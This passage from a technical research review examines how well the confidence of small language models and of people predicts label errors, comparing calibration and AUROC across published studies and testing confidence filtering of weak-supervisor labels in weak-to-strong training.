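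$$\text{at } 0.6:\quad 0.6\times(-\ln 0.6) + 0.4\times(-\ln 0.4) = 0.673$$

The loss is lowest at a probability of 0.6 and rises to 0.984 at 0.9, which is strongly overconfident. A scoring rule is called proper if its average loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability.

Cross-entropy also rewards discrimination. If the model learns to split the 100 items into one half with 35 "yes" labels and the other with 25, it can assign "yes" a probability of 0.7 in the first half and 0.5 in the second, and its loss falls to 0.652.

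Rewarding only right answers instead pushes the model toward full confidence. If it answers "yes" with probability $q$ and earns one point for each right answer, its average score per item on the 100 items is $0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest when $q$ is 1. Xie and colleagues give a similar argument for why reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher scores for its answers, makes it overconfident.

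The same reasoning applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds such easy improvements, which is plausible but unproved. To test this, they ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, so small size alone doesn't spoil calibration.

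The argument only covers data like the training data. The usual weak supervisor meets this condition because it trains on half of a dataset and labels the other half, and Burns and colleagues remark that their weak labels were well calibrated. Fine-tuning also limits confident errors on kinds of items the model can recognise. If the model were confident and mostly wrong on one of these kinds, its loss would be high, and training would change either its answers or its confidence. Koriat's participants got no such correction on deceptive questions. But a misleading cue can survive fine-tuning if the model can't distinguish the items where the cue misleads from the rest.

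### How well the probabilities rank labels

Xie and colleagues compared training methods on Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters that had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same data from seven tasks. One copy had ordinary fine-tuning, one had more reinforcement learning, and one had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

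| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Fine-tuning raised AUROC on all seven tasks. On three of them, the confidence came from asking the model whether its answer was correct, and the training data included this question. The other four are classification tasks, which are closer to what a weak supervisor does. Their average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.86.

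If 80% of the labels are right and a filter keeps the more confident half, the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Koriat's data gives a rough estimate of the gain. About 94% of the kept labels would be right with the starting model's overall AUROC and 97% after fine-tuning, so the share of wrong labels among those kept would fall by nearly half. The earlier estimate for people comparing random pairs of European countries, who were about as accurate, was 87%, but they answered different questions, so this isn't a fair comparison between people and models.

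Models without fine-tuning on the task can still rank their answers by likely correctness fairly well. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the confidence. AUROC ranged from 0.760 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.847 for the base version of Llama 3 8B.

| Model | All answers right | More confident half right |
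|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 62.7% | 80.1% |

Keeping only the more confident half of the answers multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.4 to 3.4, compared with an estimated 1.8 for the country comparisons. The chat version of Llama was four points less accurate than Gemma before this filtering and almost three points more accurate after it. The more accurate of two weak supervisors may therefore produce the worse training set once both sets of labels are filtered by confidence.

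### Adjusting for accuracy with the M-ratio

The M-ratio, introduced earlier, adjusts for how easy the task is by dividing meta-d′ by d′. d′ is calculated from the labeller's answers, and meta-d′ is the d′ that a labeller with perfect self-knowledge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

For example, suppose a labeller answers 90% of two-option questions correctly and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. With perfect self-knowledge, a labeller with 90% accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.86, and one with 75% accuracy would have an AUROC of 0.71. These accuracies correspond to d′ values of 2.56 and 1.35, so the M-ratio is 1.35/2.56, or about 0.53.

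Cacioli originally reported M-ratios for the four trivia models but withdrew them in July 2026, because the method needs a choice between two options and open-ended questions don't involve one. He had calculated d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of right and wrong answers by confidence, which forces the ratio close to 1 however good the confidence is. He also found that his automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, often because the right name appeared inside a longer sentence. After he corrected the scores, his finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence no longer held. Liu and colleagues repeat some of the withdrawn results in their survey.

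Cacioli now measures how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. On the trivia questions, the reduction was 15% for Gemma 2 and 30% for the base version of Llama 3, and this measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC. For Gemma 2, the reduction was 8% on science and technology but 28% on popular culture, so a filter that works well on one subject may do little on another.

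### Output probability, stated confidence and consistency

Small models' output probabilities flag their wrong answers better than their stated confidence does. *The First Token Knows*, a 2026 comparison of confidence signals, tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Confidence calculated from the model's probabilities for the first token (a word or part of one) of its answer had an average AUROC of 0.820. Answer consistency, with answers grouped by meaning, reached 0.793, and stated confidence reached 0.700. Measuring consistency also takes more computation, because the model has to answer each question several times.

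Results for Gemma 3 4B from three sources show how large the gap can be. The sources are Xie and colleagues, the paper *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), and Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026).

| Confidence signal | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Common-sense multiple choice (Xie and colleagues) | 0.756 |
| Spread of output probabilities | Main test set of *Distilling Self-Consistency* | 0.701 |
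| Stated confidence | Same test set | 0.554 |
| Stated confidence | Exam questions (Cacioli) | 0.528 |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same questions. The model stated maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, although only 57% of its answers were right. A predictor trained on the model's internal activations did better than either signal, with an AUROC of 0.805.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, found large differences between three small commercial models. Each model read conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics, decided whether the student had met a criterion, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Burleigh compared 2,100 such decisions with the majority view of three expert raters.

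| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Distinct ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 3 |

Flash-Lite gave nearly the same rating every time. Its average confidence was 99.4% when the human raters all agreed and 98.0% when they didn't, and its ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. It agreed with the raters much less often on the 263 decisions it rated below 99, so a lower rating did tend to mark an error. But the other 1,837 decisions shared at most two ratings, so a filter that kept the most confident half would have to choose largely at random. On the 213 decisions that divided the human raters, AUROC was 0.512, barely better than chance. The majority view is also a less reliable answer key on those decisions, which lowers the figure for any model.

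Cacioli's *Atlas* covers 33 models, most of them much larger than a typical weak supervisor, and measures stated confidence on 1,500 questions from the MMLU exam. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the other smaller models, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.767 and GPT-5.4 nano only 0.582, far below its result on the students' mathematics. A model's AUROC for stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another task or with another prompt. Average AUROC across the 33 models was highest on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and lowest on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Difficulty doesn't explain this in any simple way, because the models were least accurate on the applied questions.

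Training can make a model's reports more informative. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" in the second conversation. This is a harder test than rating a finished answer, because the model can't see the answer it gave.

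Before training, the 3B model had an AUROC of 0.601, and it was highly confident in so many wrong answers that a strict confidence filter would have worked especially badly. For the other two sizes, the paper's scores based on yes-or-no replies suggest AUROCs of about 0.56 for the 1.5B model and 0.67 for the 7B model. Park and colleagues then made many slightly altered copies of each model, scored them on both their answers and their self-reports, and moved the model's weights towards the better copies. After many rounds, all three sizes reached an AUROC of about 0.75.

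The improvement carried over to new facts. Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events, then trained it to judge its own knowledge using only ordinary trivia. Its score for telling which fictional facts it knew rose from 0.20 to 0.65, where 0 means no ability. The model probably already held some information about its own knowledge that its reports did not reflect.

The ranking of the three signals is less clear on harder tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares them for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Consistency correlated best with correctness, but stated confidence worked best for choosing which questions to answer, and the sample was too small to establish a ranking. On 50 competition mathematics problems, where the model got almost everything wrong, none of the signals worked well. The model gave a readable confidence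 rating on only three of these problems, and those ratings averaged 92%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree on whether stated confidence or output probability works better, and finds that the result can depend on the method of measurement even when the answers are the same.

### What breaks the signal

Training a base model to be a chat assistant, often using human preferences, makes it much more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests base models and their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. Each base model made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors, on at most 0.5% of the questions. The chat versions gave many wrong answers probabilities of 95% or more. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral Nemo 12B.

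Calibration depends on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example conversations, and one trained with DPO after that fine-tuning. The first two were fairly well calibrated and the third was not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing. The conversation format also affects confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

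The ranking can stay mostly intact despite this. In Cacioli's trivia test, the chat version of Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.833, only slightly below the base version's 0.847. A filter that keeps a fixed fraction of the labels would lose little, but one with a fixed threshold could fail badly. Xie and colleagues found that about 69% of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, although only 54% of all its answers were right. Even if every right answer were among the confident ones, at most 78% of the confident answers would be right. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would keep only another 6% of the answers, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change in threshold raised the share of answers kept from about 17% to 98%, so the person running the filter had much more control over how many to keep.

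A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may not be able to predict at the start which answer it will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration depends on this ability. They tested the explanation by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

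Base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often led the others by only a small margin. This wouldn't necessarily damage the ranking of labels by confidence, but a fixed confidence threshold would discard many correct labels. Chat models that reasoned first were underconfident on the school-level problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

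Liu and colleagues describe a study, limited to digit-manipulation tasks, in which longer reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to judge their own answers. Training smaller models on a large model's reasoning also weakened their self-assessment. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results on school science questions that hint at a similar effect: the average probability of the answer's words had an ECE of 0.383 in an 8B model trained on a larger model's reasoning, but 0.134 in Phi-2, an older small model without such training. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to that training.

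Many weak-to-strong experiments avoid the problem because the supervisor only picks a class, but it can still arise when the weak model writes full solutions to mathematics problems.

A model calibrated on one kind of data may be badly calibrated on another, and Xie and colleagues warn against relying on their confidence scores outside the training distribution. There is little direct evidence on how much worse the scores get. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.18 on familiar data and 0.31 on unfamiliar data, using the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. Extra calibration training reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18, so calibration error was still nearly twice as large on unfamiliar data. These were reasoning models, and ECE doesn't measure whether confidence also got worse at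 ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

Social-science annotation gives a more concrete example of the risk. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for every permitted label. Its developer trained it to give calibrated probabilities, but not on these tasks. On the median task, 81.5% of the labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. When the task was to rate empathy in peer-support conversations, only 38.3% of such labels were right, barely above the base rate of 37.1%.

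A small model could learn the task. An earlier study fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much older classifier, on the human raters' labels, and it scored 71.6 out of 100 on a measure that weights all classes equally. Jev scored 26.9, and none of the 19 other language models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested without fine-tuning scored above 31.4. The models probably hadn't learned what the raters counted as empathy, and their training hadn't lowered their confidence to match.

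## Studies in which people and models judge the same items

On the evidence so far, a fine-tuned small model's probabilities predict its errors better than people's confidence ratings predict their own. But the people and the models answered different questions, which alone could explain the difference. A few studies have given people and models the same items, or at least the same kind of task.

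### What a fair comparison needs

Even when people and a model judge the same items, a difference in accuracy can by itself create a difference in AUROC. If margins are normally distributed, as assumed earlier, a labeller with perfect self-knowledge has an AUROC of 0.61 if it gets 63% of two-option questions right, and 0.77 if it gets 81% right. If people scored 0.61 and a model 0.77 at those accuracies, the model would be better at the task, but the two would be equally good at judging their own answers.

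Testing whether people's confidence is inherently a worse signal of label error than models' therefore requires comparing people and models with equal accuracy. Someone choosing a filter only needs the AUROC without this matching.

Studies should also collect confidence ratings from both people and models, and analyse the models' output probabilities separately. Many instead compare people's ratings with a model's output probabilities, which favours the model because those probabilities usually rank answers better than its own ratings do.

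Rating scales with few points hide some of the signal in a person's confidence because they produce many ties, which are rare among a model's probabilities. Suppose half of a person's answers are right and their inner sense of confidence has an AUROC of 0.70. If they only ever choose "fairly sure" or "very sure", each half the time, the measured AUROC is 0.64.

Pooling ratings from many people can hide how well each person's confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose one person rates every right answer 5 and every wrong one 4, and another rates every right answer 2 and every wrong one 1. Each has an AUROC of 1, but if both are right half the time, the pooled ratings have an AUROC of only 0.75, because the first person's wrong answers are rated higher than the second person's right ones. If the more accurate people give higher ratings, pooling can also make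 confidence look more informative than it is for any single person.

### When only the models have trained on the task

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked people and models to judge 120 research pitches in management. Each pitch described a published article in one paragraph, without its results, authors or journal. The researchers sorted journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and counted an answer as right if it matched the tier of the journal that published the article. Each tier had 30 pitches, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

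The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each. There were also 174 junior researchers, who rated about 15 each. Everyone rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Experts | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 384 | 2,530 |
| Average accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Average confidence when right | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 3.46 | 3.40 |
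| Correlation of confidence with being right | 0.056 | 0.095 |
| p-value | 0.27 | below 0.001 |

These correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.53 for the experts and 0.56 for the juniors. The experts' correlation is not statistically significant, but with 384 ratings the margin of error is wide, from about −0.04 to 0.16. The juniors' correlation falls well inside that range, so the two groups may not differ. Under the bell-curve assumption used in earlier sections, keeping the more confident half of the ratings would raise accuracy from 36% to 38% for the experts and from 32% to 35% for the juniors.

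The researchers then fine-tuned small models on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their journal tier. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen tier relative to the four permitted answers.

| Model | All 120 pitches right | Most confident half right | Most confident tenth right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2% | 68.3% | 91.7% | 0.358 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 57.5% | 66.7% | 100% | 0.096 |
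| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.3% | 70.0% | 100% | 0.146 |

The last accuracy column is based on only 12 pitches per model. The figures for the most confident half are less noisy and imply AUROCs of about 0.63 to 0.67. Keeping only that half multiplied the models' odds of a right answer by 1.5 to 1.7, compared with an estimated 1.1 to 1.2 for the people.

Keeping the most confident half of the smallest model's labels worked, but a confidence threshold of 90% might not have. If the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.358 means that its average confidence was about 95%, so that threshold would probably have kept most of its wrong labels.

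Gong and colleagues repeated the training in seven social sciences besides management, without human judges. In all eight fields, each of the three models was significantly more confident when right than when wrong, though confidence separated right answers from wrong ones least in management. The benefit of filtering by confidence varied widely. Keeping the more confident half of Qwen3-4B's answers raised accuracy from 77% to 96% in psychology but only from 50.5% to 58% in political science.

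The main weakness of the comparison is that the models, unlike the people, had been trained on the outcome they were predicting. Also, the people in the survey rated "the quality of this research idea", but their answers were scored by where the article appeared. An editor could be confident and correct that an idea was good and still be marked wrong because the study was poorly executed and ended up in a lesser journal.

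Gong and colleagues argue that such noise affects all the models they compared equally. It probably affects people and models differently, because some of the mismatch between quality and journal is likely to be systematic. If a specialised journal in the lowest tier favours certain topics, a model trained on thousands of examples can learn to recognise them, while a person judging quality would have no reason to use that clue. The scoring also counted near misses as errors. Experts rarely agreed on the exact tier but agreed moderately on which pitches were better, so some of their confident errors may have been one tier off.

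Without fine-tuning on journal tiers, GPT-5.5, a far more capable general model, got 34% of the management pitches right, about the same as the experts. Its ECE was 0.602, which implies an average confidence of about 94%, and its confidence didn't reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones in any of the eight fields. On this task, the small models' advantage seems to come from training on true labels rather than from being models. Such training also tends to calibrate a model.

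This makes the study a poor test of whether people's confidence tracks their errors less well than models' confidence does. It is more realistic as a representation of weak-to-strong experiments, because the small supervisor in those experiments has also trained on true labels that human supervisors would lack.

### When neither has trained on the task

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested models trained on large amounts of text but not on the test itself. Each item in their benchmark, BrainBench, pairs the original abstract of a recent neuroscience article with an altered version that reports a different result, for example a decrease instead of an increase. The task is to pick the original.

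The human participants were 171 neuroscientists, from students to professors. They rated their confidence on a slider from "lower" to "higher", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. For the models, the researchers measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. They took the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice and the size of the difference in perplexity as its confidence.

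The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time and the 15 main models 81.4% on average. Accuracy rose with confidence for the neuroscientists and for every model. Luo and colleagues describe both as "calibrated", but in this report's terms the result is evidence of discrimination. The neuroscientists gave their confidence on a slider with no percentages, and the models' confidence was a difference in perplexity, so neither can be compared directly with the percentage of correct answers.

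The rounded coefficients of a regression in the paper imply that neuroscientists were right about 53% of the time when they set the confidence slider at 10 and about 72% of the time when they set it at 90. If the ratings were spread evenly along the slider, confidence would separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of roughly 0.58. Perfect self-knowledge at this accuracy would give only about 0.61, so the neuroscientists may have judged their own answers about as well as their limited knowledge allowed. The models' coefficients are in units of perplexity, so they can't be compared with the human one.

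An AUROC of 0.58 is also just within the margin of error for the management experts, so the two studies are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest. Both are consistent with a weak positive signal in experts' confidence, which is easier to detect with more ratings.

The models in the main comparison had between 6.7 and 180 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on neuroscience articles, and it was right 63% of the time, almost exactly as often as the neuroscientists. Comparing its confidence with theirs would therefore meet most of the conditions for fairness.

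*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks and compares people's confidence judgements with those of four chat models: ChatGPT, Bard/Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

| Study | Task | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting American football results | 502 |
| 2 | Predicting Oscar winners | 109 |
| 3 | Playing Pictionary, a game of guessing what a drawing shows | 164 |
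| 4 | Answering trivia questions | 110 |
| 5 | Answering questions about life at a university | 110 |

The first two studies used questions whose answers nobody could know in advance, while the other three used questions that had answers the respondent might not know. Cash and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination. People and models performed similarly on each, with the models slightly ahead, and both groups tended to be overconfident. These results suggest that much of the models' advantage in other studies disappears when they state their confidence in words and have had no special training on the task.

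People were better at adjusting their confidence to how well they had already done, which the models, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often failed to do. In a labelling project, this ability could help with deciding how strict a filter should be. If an annotator finishes a batch and realises that it went badly, the project has a reason to keep fewer labels. But this doesn't show which labels in the batch are wrong, so the filter's ranking stays the same.

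### How far confidence follows difficulty

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested whether Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o show the hard-easy effect on multiple-choice science questions at high-school, college and expert level. They concluded that models' confidence follows difficulty less closely than people's does. The human figures came from Moore and Healy's 2008 experiments, whose questions were not available, so people and models did not answer the same items.

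The paper's accuracy and calibration figures can be used to roughly estimate sensitivity, the measure that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used, which is ideally 1. The table compares high-school biology, one of the easiest sets, with expert chemistry, one of the hardest. The estimates rest on the assumption that average confidence was close to accuracy on the easy set and higher than accuracy on the hard one.

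| Kind of confidence | Accuracy, easy to hard | Confidence, easy to hard | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, stated with each answer | 90% → 31% | 90% → 81% | about 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B, output probability | 87% → 29% | 87% → 58% | about 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, stated with each answer | 95% → 35% | 95% → 84% | about 0.2 |
| GPT-4o, estimated score on ten questions | 95% → 38% | 95% → 54% | about 0.7 |

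The untrained participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment had a sensitivity of 0.37. The models' stated confidence was less sensitive, but Llama's output probabilities were probably more sensitive. Whether people or models adjust better therefore depends on whether one uses the model's stated confidence or its output probabilities.

The last row uses a method that Xu and colleagues propose. They show the model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, then collect the answers in a separate prompt. This greatly reduced overconfidence on the hardest questions, although it can cause underconfidence on easy ones. The method gives one estimate for all ten questions, so a filter could use it to choose between batches but not between labels within a batch.

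The same paper found that models' stated confidence changes with irrelevant instructions. All three models estimated higher scores when told to answer as an expert and lower scores when told to answer as a layman, while their accuracy barely changed. If every item in a batch uses the same prompt, the instruction mainly raises or lowers confidence overall without changing how the items rank by confidence.

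In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues found that an irrelevant cue had a different effect on people. They showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. Participants rated how logical each comment was and how confident they were, both from 1 to 5. Everyone saw the same comments, but different groups were given different information about who had written them.

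| Stated author | Fallacious comments | Sound comments |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 2.40 | 3.87 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 |

When participants believed that a human was the main author, they rated fallacious comments as more logical by almost one point on average, and the gap between the average ratings of fallacious and sound comments shrank from 1.47 points to less than 0.5. Their confidence stayed the same. Across all groups, it averaged 3.86 for fallacious comments and 3.90 for sound ones.

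A confidence filter would therefore have kept about as many labels from the misled groups as from the others, although the misled groups' labels were much worse. The study compares confidence only between types of comment, so it doesn't show whether, within a group, confidence was higher for right judgements than for wrong ones.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and the stated author made almost no difference to their judgements. Their confidence averaged 4.0 to 4.7, higher than the people's. Nahar and colleagues also found that the stated author hardly changed the confidence of two smaller models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. For Qwen, stated confidence and output probability were moderately correlated, at about 0.5. For Gemma, the correlation was only 0.31 on fallacious comments and 0.19 on sound ones, so selecting its labels by stated confidence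 would give a rather different set from selecting them by output probability.

### Whether the same items mislead people and models

A model that ignores who wrote a comment may still have deceptive items of its own. There is weak evidence of this in the fallacy study, where the three large models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition and were also more confident in their ratings of these. They were stricter on false dilemmas, which present two options as the only ones, but less confident. People showed nearly the opposite pattern, with comparatively low confidence on hasty generalisations, which misled them more than most other fallacies did.

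For these comments, a filter based on stated confidence would tend to keep the models' judgements on the fallacies the models handled worst, but discard people's judgements on one of the fallacies people handled worst. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Koriat's finding that people are surer of popular wrong answers. The evidence is thin because there were only about six fallacious comments of each type, and the models were large and not trained on the task.

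Earlier work on logic puzzles found that some items mislead both people and models. In *Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested models on arguments whose logic conflicts with common knowledge. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk, but many people reject the argument because the conclusion is false. Like people, large models of the time reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logic. A later version of the paper added that the models' confidence was related to how long people took to answer.

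*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape et al., 2024) found that larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family reasoned more logically than smaller ones and than people. Even the largest drew confident but wrong conclusions from certain arguments, and some of the models' errors matched known human biases. Current models reason far better, but weak supervisors are small by design, so they may keep such errors longer than the best models do. Models can also learn a misleading cue from human writing, in which case people and models would err on the same items.

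On other tasks, people and models mostly find different items hard. Luo and colleagues compared how difficult each of the 200 BrainBench test cases was for neuroscientists and for models. The correlation averaged 0.15 between a model and the neuroscientists, and 0.75 between two models. Each case had only about five human answers, and the resulting noise lowers the first correlation. If true human accuracy varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, correcting for that noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.2.

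The research pitches give a similar result. On the 89 pitches where the experts' vote had a clear winner, the experts were right 41.6% of the time and a pair of fine-tuned models 60.8%. At least one of the two groups was right 77.5% of the time, close to the 77% expected if their errors were independent. The fine-tuned models agreed with each other far more than the human judges did.

Burns and colleagues compared human ratings of difficulty, GPT-4's ratings and the weak model's confidence on the original weak-to-strong tasks. The measures agreed well on mathematics problems but poorly on some of the language tasks. A filter that discards a small model's low-confidence labels would therefore remove mostly problems that people also find hard when applied to mathematics. It would remove a different set on those language tasks, so the remaining training data would be a poor guide to what a filter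 on human labels would keep.

The high correlation between models also matters for filtering. If the strong student finds the same items hard as its weak supervisor does, filtering the supervisor's labels removes items on which the student is also unsure and may need help. Filtering human labels would do less harm, because it would be more likely to remove items that the student finds easy and could probably answer without those labels.

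### What depends on training, task and scale

The most widespread difference between people and models is that they get different items wrong, though mathematics and some logic puzzles are partial exceptions. Models' advantage in ranking their own answers is less general. It was clear for models fine-tuned on journal tiers, absent for GPT-5.5 on the same pitches, and slight in the five studies by Cash and colleagues. Weak-to-strong experiments use fine-tuned supervisors, so their conditions are those that favour models most.

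How informative people's confidence is depends just as much on the task. When Koriat's participants compared random pairs of European countries, their confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, about the same as that of the fine-tuned models on management pitches. People were right on 79% of those comparisons but on only about a third of the pitches. Human confidence can thus be as informative as a small model's when people know the subject reasonably well, but they are unlikely to know it that well on tasks beyond their competence.

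Model size made little difference within the range that Gong and colleagues tested. Averaged over the eight fields, keeping the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time, so this is a weak test of scale. Many weak-to-strong experiments use supervisors far smaller than either.

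None of these comparisons separates the items that most people get wrong from the rest, so they don't test Koriat's reversal directly. The junior researchers' ratings come closest, with about 21 per pitch. Their most common answer was wrong on 61 of the 103 pitches that had a clear winner. If confidence followed the popular answer, it would have been higher for right answers on some pitches and for wrong answers on others. These effects could have cancelled out to give the weak overall correlation.

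Guessing is at least as likely an explanation, because the juniors agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance. Gong and colleagues have published the individual ratings, so anyone could check whether the juniors' confidence reverses on the pitches the majority misjudged, and whether the fine-tuned models' confidence does the same.

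## Training experiments that keep only the weak model's confident labels

A fine-tuned small model usually assigns higher probabilities to its correct labels than to its wrong ones, so keeping only the confident labels can make a training set more accurate. But that doesn't guarantee a better student, which is the aim. Several groups have tested whether filtering helps by training one student on the filtered labels and another on all of them.

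### The first test

Burns and colleagues ran the first such test in an appendix to the original weak-to-strong paper. They kept the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the weak supervisor was most confident about and trained the strong student on those alone. The weak labels were typically well calibrated, which seemed to favour this filter, but it helped only when the labels were very bad, about 60% accurate, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The result was the same for language tasks and chess puzzles. The experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so a milder filter might have done better.

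A filter this strict would keep only 2,500 to 10,000 of the 50,000 puzzles that the chess supervisor labelled. The error bound in the theory section also suggests that such a filter is worth using only when the labels are poor to begin with.

The other drawback is that the remaining examples are easier. Burns and colleagues measured this effect separately by training models on easy examples with true labels. For the language tasks, they defined an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that got it right along with every larger model. They then trained models on the examples below various difficulty cutoffs, using the same number of examples each time. Test accuracy generally rose with the cutoff, although small models got worse again once the examples were too hard for them to fit. Large models often did well even when trained only on easy examples.

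Chess puzzles come with difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on the average test puzzle, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. A filter that kept only easy puzzles would have this drawback even if every label it kept were right.

Later work also found that training on easy data has limits. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the recorded answers of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of every question in six test sets. They sorted each set into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty. On a set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring bins, but its performance dropped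 quickly in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large, fine-tuning could leave a model worse than before. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that training on easy data improved results on easy test items but worsened them on hard ones. A confidence filter is usually less extreme than training only on easy data, because it leaves some hard questions in the training set.

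How much the student loses this way depends on how one measures difficulty. Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of the language examples, as a rough proxy for human judgement. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% by this rating did well on the harder examples. Burns and colleagues warn that noise in the ratings may have made this result look better than it should, presumably because some hard examples ended up in the easy set. Kordi and colleagues suspect the same problem in earlier studies that relied on human measures of difficulty. They found that measures such as school grade mostly correlated only weakly with difficulty for models, which supports the earlier point that filtering human labels would remove fewer of the questions that are hard for the student.

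### Filtering by agreement across versions of a question

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tried a milder filter that uses answer consistency instead of output probability. They fine-tune the weak supervisor on true labels as usual, and then do the following:

1. They make several versions of each question. For multiple-choice questions, they change the order of the options. For mathematics problems, GPT-4o rewords the question without changing its meaning.
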